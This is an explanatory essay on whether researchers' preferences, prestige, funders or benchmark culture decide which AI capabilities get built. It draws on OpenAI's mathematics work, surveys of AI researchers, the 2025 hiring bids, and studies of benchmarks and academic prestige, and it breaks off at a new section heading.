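# How researchers' preferences and prestige shape which AI capabilities get built

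## What would it mean for researchers to decide what AI gets built?

A capability is something an AI system can do, such as writing software or proving a theorem. The most capable systems come from frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the current limit of ability. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, over a huge number of examples and attempts, until its outputs improve. This takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, and the labs also need compute to test and run the finished models.

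Researchers have their own preferences about what to work on. Those who consider the same set of problems worth working on share a research agenda, and those who do well on it gain prestige, or standing among their peers, which brings attention, good students, jobs and funding. People disagree about whether these preferences and rewards determine which capabilities exist, or whether the people who pay for staff and compute do. Persuading researchers is a way to change AI mainly if researchers are the ones who decide.

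### One capability, from idea to product

Mathematics is a convenient example because the people involved have discussed it at length. On September 8, 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents (copies of a model that work on a task without step-by-step direction) had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million award. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the agents ran on a model the public could not use, and OpenAI had the proof checked in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics.

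A capability like this one passes through five steps. A researcher picks the problem, peers reward the work, an employer gives it staff and compute, the company trains a model, and a product ships. Different people can stop or redirect the capability at each step.

A few months before the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students, Alex Wei of OpenAI and two colleagues decided to prepare a model for it. Wei had been thinking about mathematical proofs for a while. He and a teammate, Sheryl Hsu, explained the choice in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). Graders can usually agree on whether a proof is correct, but not on how good a poem is. Wei and Hsu had also competed in mathematics as students, and AI researchers know the olympiad well. Only the first reason is technical.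 A researcher who wants to do something else can end a project at this step without anyone outside hearing about it.

Peers are the next group with influence over a project. Noam Brown, the third member of the team, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that a fair number of colleagues were sceptical when Wei pitched a new technique, but everybody felt that Wei should be free to try it, and support grew as evidence came in. Two months before the contest, another OpenAI researcher put the chance of a gold medal at less than one in three. Colleagues can end a project at this stage by showing no interest in it, even if nobody forbids it. Outsiders have less influence. Mathematicians were split over the Navier–Stokes result, and some feared that such systems would weaken human understanding and effort, according to The Straits Times'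 *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). But they raised their objections after the proof was finished, and they had no say over how OpenAI used its computers.

The people who do have that say sit at the third step. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that every month or two he and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet and allocate compute to match. Researchers try to strike backroom deals for chips. Chen said the hardest decisions are those to deny a project funding for now. Leaders can also close down a whole line of work. OpenAI abandoned video generation in favour of its core language models, which its president considered the right technology to bet on, according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Refusal at this step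 has little consequence for the manager but nearly ends the project, because a researcher can do little with an idea without compute.

The capability starts to exist in the next stage, training. For mathematics the labs rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training process strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* reports that more compute improves performance here, as it does elsewhere in AI. The people who design the rewards can change what the model becomes good at. The introduction to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team* acknowledges that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which worked through a problem at length before answering, was better at maths than at writing essays. The effect of these choices may fade, though. Wei's team deliberately avoided methods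 that would work only for mathematics, and Hsu told Scientific American that others at OpenAI were already applying the team's methods elsewhere. Someone who objects to one use of a general technique has few ways to remove only that use.

Release is the last step, and it is when most outsiders first see a capability. Executives, safety staff, regulators and customers can all hold a product back or narrow it. The olympiad techniques were not in GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, and the Navier–Stokes model was still internal when its proof came out. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to "an internal OpenAI system". The company could use the capability on one of the hardest problems in mathematics without selling it to anyone, so by the time anyone decides whether to release a capability, it has already been built.

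### The counterfactual test

To tell whether researchers decided that a capability would be built, we can ask whether anyone would have built it, and when, if researchers had wanted something else. If the same thing would have happened anyway, a researcher who picked the problem, won praise for the work and saw the result released did not decide what got built. There are four possible outcomes.

- Never built: nobody trains a model that has the capability.
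- Built later: the capability arrives after a delay, which may be weeks or decades.
- Built elsewhere: another company or country trains it instead.
- Built but used under limits: the capability exists, and rules, safeguards or a refusal to release it restrict who can use it and for what.

Limits on use can be worthwhile, but they leave the trained capability in place, and later managers can lift them. A new policy commitment published by a lab may change what its customers can do, what its models learn, or neither.

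If Wei's team had spent that summer on something else, an AI would still have reached gold level at the olympiad in July 2025. Google DeepMind's system scored 35 points out of 42 in the same contest, the same as the Wei team's system.

Reasoning models in general are harder to judge. Chen called OpenAI's bet on them "very unpopular" at the time, since existing training methods were working well and few people saw why a lab should invest in anything else. Yet once o1 was out, the method spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic within a few months, according to Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. Those labs had seen that the method worked, and copying a success takes far less nerve than making the first bet. The counterfactual depends on how long they would have waited without an example, and the few months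 they took to copy the method give only a lower bound on that.

Even a rumour can prompt a successful research effort, as *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) shows in its account of both sides of a bitter dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on the problem, using AI models heavily, and had a breakthrough on August 15. On September 1, OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It set its unreleased model to work on all the open ones and had its Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after launching the first agents. The whole effort used some 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) of output, which Willison priced at $15 million at the public rates for another OpenAI model. If OpenAI's researchers had wanted something else that week, the world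 would probably have had a proof soon anyway. But the two efforts were not fully independent, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's products. The company said it was unlikely that de-identified data from that use had helped to improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

In each of these cases, the answer depends on how many researchers want something else. If one researcher declines the work, a lab may lose a few months, and if a whole lab declines, a rival builds the capability instead. The capability is likely to be built later or never built only if most of the people able to do the work decline. The maths story doesn't come close to testing this, because nearly everyone involved wanted the same thing.

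Older science has the same pattern. In *The Matthew Effect in Science*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1968) counted at least 32 discoveries by the physicist Lord Kelvin that other people also made independently. Kelvin was therefore replaceable, but it took 30 people to contribute what he did alone. Merton thought this concentration mattered in itself, because one eminent scientist can focus a whole field's attention on ideas that would otherwise be scattered.

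### How attention piles up

Merton's paper is better known for the idea in its title, the Matthew effect. Drawing on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, he argued that well-known scientists get disproportionate credit for their work, while unknown ones get too little for comparable work. He named the effect after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more. When two people make the same discovery, the famous one tends to get the recognition, and when a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, readers remember the famous name.

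This is more than an unfairness between individuals, because scientists can turn recognition into laboratories, equipment and students, which help them produce the next result and gain more recognition. Merton called the general principle cumulative advantage. His example was six American universities that trained 22 percent of the country's doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but 69 percent of the PhDs who later won Nobel prizes. He expected the process to matter more as science came to depend on expensive, centralised equipment, which now includes compute.

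Eminent scientists also pass on their taste in problems. The laureates said that choosing the right problem mattered as much as solving it, and that they had learned how to choose in the laboratories where they trained. Of 55 American laureates, 34 had worked as young scientists under earlier prizewinners. If AI is similar, many researchers will come to take for granted the preferences of a few admired people from the decade before.

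Figures like these cannot separate the influence of a prestigious name from the possibility that good institutions choose good people, and Merton admitted that almost nothing was known about how often journal editors favoured famous authors. *The role of the Matthew effect in science* (2006) starts from the puzzle that eminent researchers who benefit from the effect regard it as a pathology, yet scientists continue to give credit in the same way.

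Whereas the Matthew effect concentrates resources on certain people, a bandwagon concentrates them on certain problems. Joan Fujimura (1988), in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, described a bandwagon as a situation in which large numbers of people, laboratories and organisations commit their resources to one approach. She studied the theory that normal genes can turn into cancer genes, or oncogenes. Early proponents offered the theory together with a standard set of laboratory techniques, so a newcomer could design a project likely to yield publishable results before the grant ran out. Each laboratory that joined made it safer for others to join. The US National Institutes of Health funded 54 oncogene projects with $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 with $103.2 million in 1987. The agency had only created the category in 1983, so some of the growth may be relabelling, but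 its support for genetic manipulation in cancer research as a whole also rose about twelvefold in the decade to 1987. Fujimura found that by 1984 researchers were joining mainly because it was a bandwagon.

The rush into reasoning models after o1 resembles this, though McGrew gave a less sociological explanation. He said a new technique makes many easy improvements possible, so it makes sense for every lab to pursue them. From outside, people who have each judged well look much like people who are following one another. The difference becomes visible only when the gains run out, because people who were following one another will keep going for a while.

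### Three rival answers

Researchers seem to steer what AI gets built, but within limits set by their lab's goals. OpenAI's reasoning work began as a bet that most of the field thought unwise, and the olympiad medal began with one person's pitch. Alpöge, who announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude in November 2026, had been drawn to the problem since student days, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Skilled people are also scarce and costly. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, a White House document of January 2025, put labour at 29 to 49 percent of total costs at labs that train frontier models. But Hsu said that OpenAI's goal was to build general AI and models that people can use, and that everything in the olympiad project had to serve it. A proposal that didn't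 might have been less welcome.

Others hold that the people who control money and compute decide what gets built. They approve projects and can end a line of work quickly, and very few institutions could have run 10,000 agents on the basis of a rumour. But they still need ideas to fund. Chen told Core Memory that OpenAI spends more compute on exploratory research than on training its final models, which means that much of the budget goes to testing researchers' hunches. Chen is hard to place in either camp because he is a researcher by background and coaches the US team for school programming contests, but he is also the person who turns projects down.

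On the third view, no one decides the field's direction. Merton wrote that the reward system shapes who gets the means to do science "without deliberate intent on the part of any group". Researchers pick problems with clear scores and an audience, managers fund what has begun to work, and rivals match one another. Together these choices set a direction that no one planned. The maths story fits this view rather well, from the choice of a famous contest to the race that a rumour set off. But the view also has weak points. Specific institutions create some of the rewards, such as the Millennium prizes that the Clay Mathematics Institute put up in 2000, and an account based on fashion doesn't easily explain people who go against the fashion and succeed.

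Suppose a hundred respected researchers lost interest in some capability tomorrow. If researchers' preferences determine what gets built, the capability arrives years late or not at all, even if budgets stay the same. If money determines it, their employers hire replacements and the capability arrives roughly on schedule. If the reward system determines it, younger people take up the abandoned problem for the credit it still brings, and the hundred make a difference only if their loss of interest lowers that credit.

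## What do AI researchers want to work on, and what will they give up for it?

How much researchers' preferences can change AI depends on what those preferences are and how firmly people hold them. A stated preference is what someone reports in a survey or interview, without having to give anything up. A revealed preference is one we infer from a choice in which the person gave something up, such as taking the lower-paid of two jobs. There is plenty of evidence about AI researchers' stated preferences but rather little about their revealed ones. Most of the evidence on stated preferences comes from surveys that around nine in ten recipients did not answer.

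### Stated preferences

In *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (2020), Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked people with recent AI doctorates from top US universities what makes a job attractive. Of the 2,325 people they emailed, 254 (11 percent) completed the survey. Between 64 and 70 percent rated each of four factors as extremely important: room to grow, good colleagues and culture, interesting technical challenges, and the freedom to pursue their own research interests. About half said the same of salary, location and social impact, and fewer said it of access to compute. Three-quarters would consider a job in academia, 68 percent one at a large company and 31 percent one in government.

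These answers probably overstate how much the field cares about research freedom, because academics made up 54 percent of the respondents but only 34 percent of such graduates in an earlier CSET count. Respondents also reported what had mattered most when they chose their first job after the doctorate. Social impact mattered less in that choice than in their ratings of an attractive job, while location mattered more. Part of the gap may exist because respondents could pick only five considerations for the real decision but could rate every consideration highly for the imagined job.

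AI professionals' willingness to work on a project depends heavily on its purpose. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, wrote to about 4,000 AI professionals at US companies and received 160 responses, or 4 percent. Of those who gave a view on working on projects funded by the US Department of Defense, 38 percent were positive, nearly 40 percent were neutral and under a quarter were negative. Those who answered a further question each read about one of five hypothetical contracts. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather to help US disaster relief, 18 (86 percent) were willing to work on it, compared with 8 of the 19 (42 percent) who read about augmented-reality headsets for US soldiers. These groups were tiny, but the gap between humanitarian and battlefield work was statistically significant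 when the groups were combined.

People most often said they would avoid working on a battlefield contract if their employer bid for one. Very few considered resigning or protesting in public. A researcher gives up little by avoiding a project, and the employer loses little if a colleague is happy to take over.

Many researchers disagree with the frontier labs about the direction of the field. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). It received 475 responses, 67 percent from academics and 19 percent from corporate researchers, but its description of the sample gives no response rate. In the survey, 77 percent prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means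 AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Seventy-six percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

The respondents also had technical preferences. About 62 percent of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. The frontier labs continued with language models trained by reinforcement learning, and four months after the report came out, such models reached gold level at the mathematical olympiad. If the sample is representative of the field, the labs needed only a few hundred researchers who shared their preferences, not a majority.

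The largest survey of researchers' views on risk is reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers. Some 7.6 percent started the survey, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3 percent of those invited. Of these respondents, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. When asked in an open question what one thing worried them most, about 11 percent named malicious use, 10 percent misuse, 9 percent misinformation and 7 percent jobs. Only 3 percent named existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparably bad. A majority also thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities, which would be surprising if researchers like them were setting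 those priorities.

The 3 percent figure is compatible with the results of an earlier survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, collected predictions from 2,778 researchers in October 2023, and the median respondent put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5 percent or more. Someone can think that extinction has a 5 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are, but an open question that allows only one answer also hides any other worries a researcher has.

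Researchers also choose whether to answer surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions because he thought many of them adopted an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that 15 percent of those it contacted took part, that its invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 percent median. The result is therefore unlikely to have come from worried researchers being more willing to respond, though smaller biases are still possible.

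Opinion may have changed since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey in November in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The question differs too much from the 2024 ones to measure a trend. Researchers can also want the field to slow down and still work at a frontier lab.

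### What scientists pay for freedom

Comparing the salaries of scientists who can publish their research with those of scientists who can't may hide how much they value publishing, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Suppose a brilliant biologist earns $120,000 at a company that lets her publish, and an average one earns $90,000 at a company that forbids it. If the brilliant biologist turned down $145,000 from a company that forbids publishing, she gave up $25,000 a year for the freedom to publish, even though she earns $30,000 more than the average one.

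The economist Scott Stern used this idea in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, a study of postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers before accepting one. His statistical model gives each researcher a separate baseline salary, known as a fixed effect, to account for whatever makes that person valuable to every employer, so it compares offers made to the same person. Jobs with more freedom to do science paid less, even when Stern left out academic jobs. Economists usually quote the discount as about a quarter of salary. The finding depends on the fixed effects, so a survey that only compared well-paid with badly paid scientists could have missed it.

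*The Price of Silence* draws on a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that allow or restrict publishing. The extra pay they would need to give up publishing varied widely around the average, and some would give it up for no extra pay. People who valued publications mainly as a help in the job market needed less than people who wanted to advance knowledge, perhaps because money is a better substitute for career prospects than for a contribution to science. Scientists with more ability and better training needed more extra pay.

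These are again stated prices, but the variation among scientists matters for anyone hoping that researchers' tastes will constrain a lab. An employer that wants secrecy can hire the people who mind it least, so it doesn't have to pay what the average scientist would demand. It runs into difficulty only when it needs more people than that group contains, or needs especially able researchers.

### The bidding of 2025

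AI researchers faced much larger trade-offs in the summer of 2025, when Meta tried to staff a new "superintelligence" lab by hiring from its rivals. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses, and that none of his best people had accepted. Several OpenAI researchers moved to Meta in the following weeks. One of them, Lucas Beyer, denied that he and the two colleagues who moved with him had received $100 million for signing.

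Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in July that many of his employees had turned Meta down and that some would not speak to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He attributed the refusals to belief in Anthropic's mission. He refused to match individual offers because he thought doing so would be unfair to equally skilled colleagues. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, had declined a Meta package that might have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description inaccurate, and Tulloch joined the company in October.

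Much of this testimony comes from chief executives, who benefit from a reputation for loyal staff. Researchers' own reasons would be better evidence, and some people outside the bidding have given theirs. Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier, two academics, gave their reasons in Frazier (2026), *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*. They fear that as labs draw professors and students away from universities, society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. Others give up jobs at the labs. Chivers (2026), *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned over the risks of superintelligence.

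Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had helped to found a start-up, declined about $125 million over four years from Meta and then accepted about $250 million over the same period, according to The New York Times. These decisions put limits on how much he valued staying where he was, apart from the pay. Suppose he expected to earn $25 million in those four years if he stayed (this figure is invented). Everything else he liked about staying must then have been worth at least $100 million to him, because he gave up that much by declining the first offer, and no more than $225 million, because he accepted the second. Most refusals are not followed by a second offer, so they show only the minimum.

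Even the lower number is unreliable. If Deitke thought his share of the start-up would be worth $150 million, he could have declined $125 million for purely financial reasons. He may also have expected Meta to raise its offer, as it did, in which case his refusal was a bargaining move and doesn't set a minimum on what he would give up to stay. Reported totals often include shares and bonuses that may never pay out. The price also covers every difference between the two jobs, including the colleagues, the boss and the amount of independence, so we can't use it to work out what he would have paid for any one of them. Stern could isolate the value of the freedom to do science because he had data on many offers to many people. Nobody has published a comparable set of offers to AI researchers.

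### People invent for people like themselves

Researchers' backgrounds can also shape what gets made, even when no one gives up any pay, because people notice problems they have met in their own lives, as Wei and Hsu did with competition mathematics. Rembrand Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson (2021), in *Who Do We Invent For?*, tested this idea on US biomedical patents filed between 1976 and 2010, using text analysis to identify inventions focused on women's health. All-female teams were 35 percent more likely than all-male teams to produce such inventions. The pattern held across research areas, which counts against the explanation that women simply work in different fields. They estimated that thousands of inventions focused on women's needs were never made because there were too few women inventors.

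In *Social Push and the Direction of Innovation*, Elias Einiö, Josh Feng and Xavier Jaravel found a similar pattern for social class, using data from the United States and Finland. Innovators tend to create products whose buyers resemble them in sex, age and socio-economic status. To check whether experience causes this, they studied entrepreneurs who had been placed, almost by chance, among peers from poorer families. These entrepreneurs were more likely to later make necessities.

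AI shows hints of the same pattern. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, where 18 percent of respondents were women, 8 percent of women named bias as their greatest worry, compared with 4 percent of men. A field with more women might therefore put more work into fairness. But the effect is probably weaker for frontier models than for medical patents. A small team can patent a treatment for a condition its members know well, while a researcher at a frontier lab needs a share of the compute and works on general-purpose systems.

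### Do the reasons matter if people sort themselves?

A sceptic might say that people take the job first and find a principle to justify it afterwards. One result from the defence survey fits this suspicion. More than 75 percent of respondents trusted their own employer at least a fair amount to develop AI in the public interest, but only a minority trusted US technology companies in general. All the respondents worked at AI companies in the United States, so it's hard to see how most of them could be right that their own employer is an exception.

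A more charitable reading is that people join companies they already trust. Respondents who had worked for an employer with defence contracts were more positive about defence work, and here too the job may have changed their views or their views may have led them to it. A single survey can't separate the two explanations. Following the same people from before they were hired until some years afterwards would help.

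Researchers' reasons for choosing an employer are more useful for predicting what they will do next than for explaining what they have done. A researcher who turned down Meta because of Anthropic's mission might leave Anthropic if the mission changed, while one who did so because Anthropic's shares were rising would leave if they fell. Arguments about safety would have little effect on the second researcher.

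If labs mostly attract people who agree with them, support for a lab's plans among its own staff is weak evidence that the plans are good. Such sorting also means that someone could persuade most of the world's AI researchers and hardly affect the people who train frontier models. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, three-quarters of researchers work in universities or research organisations. A lab with an unpopular agenda would still have to recruit from a smaller pool or pay more, but this would seriously constrain it only if too few people in that pool could do the work.

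## How do benchmarks and prestige decide which work counts?

Researchers form their preferences partly by seeing which results the leading conferences accept and which universities and people others copy. In AI, these conferences have mostly accepted results with a high score on a benchmark, a shared dataset or task that researchers use to rank systems.

### From a dataset to a career

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues) defines a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric, which a community adopts as its common way to compare methods. In speech recognition, for example, someone first narrows the problem to a task, such as transcribing recorded English sentences. They collect recordings with correct transcripts, release some for training and hold back the rest as a test. The metric turns performance on the test into one number, here the share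 of words a system gets right. Teams submit their systems to a referee, who scores them and publishes a ranking, or leaderboard. The top system is the "state of the art" until another one beats it.

Benchmark rankings affect researchers' careers. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) argues that a state-of-the-art score gradually replaced theoretical novelty as what a paper needed to get into the main machine-learning conferences, though a score was never enough by itself. Employers and funders judge researchers partly by those acceptances. The safest way to get published is therefore to make a slight improvement to the current best method. A researcher with an unusual idea has to beat a method that other people have spent years tuning.

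### How DARPA learned to trust a number

From the 1960s to the 1980s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave a few AI laboratories large grants and asked for little in return. Its managers often couldn't judge the work, and some went by how nervous a speaker looked. Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, said it attracted funders in the same way as schemes for turning water into gasoline, and most of its funding disappeared.

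Koch and Peterson credit the remedy to Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget. In 1985 he proposed a competition in which teams would run their systems on recordings they had never seen. The team with the most accurate system would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Charles Wayne, who had just come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987, between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical one from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed this kind of statistical system as "dumb engineering", but it won narrowly. The next year, with five more teams invited, it beat the rule-based system decisively.

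A manager could now use one figure to show what the money had bought, without understanding the theory. Raji and colleagues give part of the credit to Fred Jelinek of IBM, and add that researchers who had once updated their results twice a year could now test an idea every hour. Some disliked the contests, and one compared them to being back in first grade. Researchers also lost some freedom because DARPA now chose the problems and decided what counted as solving them, and a funder with that control can steer a field without telling anyone which method to use.

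### One measure of progress

Koch and Peterson place this episode in a three-part history of the field, based on 45 interviews, archives and a computer analysis of publications. Until 1987, most leading researchers tried to build thinking machines out of explicit rules. Rival schools disagreed about what intelligence was and had no shared test to settle the matter. From 1987 to 2011, accuracy on benchmarks became the main measure of success, but reviewers still cared about theory and efficiency, and several families of methods competed. Deep learning took over after a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. It uses neural networks with many layers, which improve as they get larger and train on more data.

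To check this story against publications, they searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues, dated 1993 to 2018, for keywords linked to five approaches. The number of deep learning papers rose sharply from 2013. The numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field fell.

Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture, meaning that the field has only one way of producing knowledge and one way of measuring progress. They grant that this has brought enormous progress, but they think the field gave up explainability and efficient use of data and electricity to get it, because the leaderboards rewarded only accuracy.

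Their own chronology suggests that benchmarks alone didn't cause this, since the field had benchmarks for 25 years and still had many competing methods. Around 2012, data and suitable chips became more plentiful, and neural networks could use them far better than rival methods could. Benchmarks made that advantage obvious and gave researchers using other methods a career reason to switch. The keyword counts are also consistent with the simpler explanation that people moved to deep learning because it worked.

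The history stops in 2021, before reasoning models. OpenAI's researchers bet on those models when the idea was unpopular, so the monoculture left some room for dissent, at least inside a rich lab. But the olympiad team also chose mathematics partly because people can agree on whether a proof is correct. Reinforcement learning makes such agreement more valuable, because if a computer can score a task, a lab can use the score as a reward during training and as a test afterwards. This makes capabilities that are easy to grade easier to build, as well as easier to publish work on.

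### Who makes the tests

If benchmarks set the agenda, it matters who makes them. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied this using data from Papers With Code, a website that recorded which papers used which datasets. They grouped the papers by task, such as face recognition, and measured how evenly the papers in each group were spread across the available datasets.

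Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. To calculate it, take the difference in use between each pair of datasets, average these differences, and divide by twice the average use per dataset. (This version includes the correction for small samples that they applied.)

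In 2020, the median Gini coefficient for dataset use in task communities was 0.6. A group that used four datasets 20 times in all would have this coefficient if one dataset got 14 uses and the others two each. Three of the six pairs of datasets would differ by 12 uses and the other three wouldn't differ, so the average difference would be 6. Dividing that by 10, which is twice the average number of uses per dataset, gives 0.6. After allowing for the size and age of each community, researchers estimated that concentration had risen by 0.113 since 2015. This is slightly more than the rise in the example if the split had started at 12, 3, 3 and 2 uses, which has a coefficient of 0.5.

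Dataset creation was also concentrated. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of the 43,140 uses that the team could trace. Many groups also used datasets designed for other tasks. Only about 7 percent of papers on image generation used a dataset made for that purpose. Language researchers were an exception. They made more of their own datasets, and concentration rose more slowly in their field.

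*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports a similar imbalance. The most popular 10 percent of language datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others combined, and in computer vision the top 5 percent matched the rest. This is weak confirmation, since the data came from the same website. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) finds that a few reused datasets still dominate at least one part of the field, research on systems that suggest films or products.

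Koch and colleagues accept that some concentration is necessary, because nobody can compare two methods tested on different data, and few institutions can afford to label a million images. They suspect that the Matthew effect also favours successful benchmarks and the elite institutions behind them, but they did not test whether those institutions' interests then shape what everyone else studies. Their closest evidence is from face recognition, where companies, the US military or the Chinese government had been the only funders of four of the eight leading datasets.

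### The values in a hundred papers

Benchmarks reward whatever their metrics count, but researchers can still explain in their papers why their work is worth doing. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined these explanations in the 100 most cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, the most prestigious of the long-running machine-learning conferences. Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and marked every sentence that presented some quality as desirable. Their list of values began with ethical principles from earlier work, and they added others as they found them.

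| What the paper did | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Valued performance | 96% |
| Valued generalization (working on new data) | 89% |
| Valued building on past work | 88% |
| Valued quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Valued efficiency | 84% |
| Valued novelty | 77% |
| Connected the work to a societal need, with at least some justification | 15% |
| Mentioned a possible negative effect | 2% |

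None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. The share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24 percent in the two earlier years to 55 percent in the two later years.

Coding text in this way involves judgment. Two annotators reading the same paper agreed on 87 percent of their decisions about sentences, but most values are absent from most sentences, so two people who marked very little would also agree most of the time. On a statistic that corrects for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, annotators scored 0.45 for the values in each paper, which Birhane and colleagues call moderate. Annotators agreed much more closely about which values were most common overall, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

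A greater difficulty is that a paper is a poor guide to its author's motives. Conference papers are short, and someone who cares about medicine may leave it out of a paper on faster optimization because reviewers won't ask about it. This hardly matters for the question of what earns prestige, because the text still shows what authors think reviewers want. The sample does limit the finding, because highly cited papers aren't typical and the newest date from 2019. NeurIPS now requires ethics review and lists safety among its topics, so a repeat of the study would probably find more mentions of harm, though the research itself may not have changed.

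### Where an idea starts

University departments also have prestige. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, studied how ideas spread when universities hire each other's graduates. Their data covered 5,032 computer scientists at all 205 doctorate-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada. Eighteen departments had trained half of them. Only 12 percent worked at a more prestigious department than the one that trained them, with prestige defined as a department's success in placing its graduates as faculty elsewhere.

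The team found 241 cases in which a department published on one of five topics for the first time. In 88 of them, or 37 percent, the department had hired someone who already worked on the topic, and 81 percent of those hires had moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one.

Some of these matches would occur by chance, so the team randomly shuffled the paper titles and counted again. For mechanism design, which studies the rules of auctions and similar systems, hiring accounted for 48 percent of adoptions, compared with 21 percent in the shuffled data. For deep learning the figures were 35 and 34 percent, so hiring had no detectable effect on the topic that went on to dominate AI. Morgan and colleagues suggest that deep learning was so popular that departments took it up without waiting to hire a specialist, though the team may also have missed some cases. Public benchmark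 results could have helped by showing that the method worked, but the team didn't test this.

They then simulated an idea spreading like a disease. One department starts with the idea. Each graduate it has placed elsewhere gives the idea one chance to spread to that graduate's new department, with a fixed probability representing the idea's quality. Every department that catches the idea passes it on in the same way, until it stops spreading.

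Suppose one department has placed 30 graduates and another has placed two, all at different universities (these numbers are invented). A mediocre idea with a 10 percent chance of spreading through each graduate has a 96 percent chance of leaving the first department but only a 19 percent chance of leaving the second. If the chance per graduate is 50 percent, those figures rise to almost 100 percent and 75 percent. Prestige therefore helps weak ideas most. In the full simulation, too, good ideas tended to travel widely from most starting points, while weaker ones did so mainly from the top departments. When the team also let ideas jump at random to unconnected departments, as they might through conferences or reading, the top departments' advantage shrank only a little.

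The simulation shows what would happen if ideas spread this way, and the hiring records support that assumption for four out of five topics. In the simulation, an idea's quality also doesn't depend on where it comes from, but if better departments produce better ideas, some of their influence is deserved.

### When a star dies

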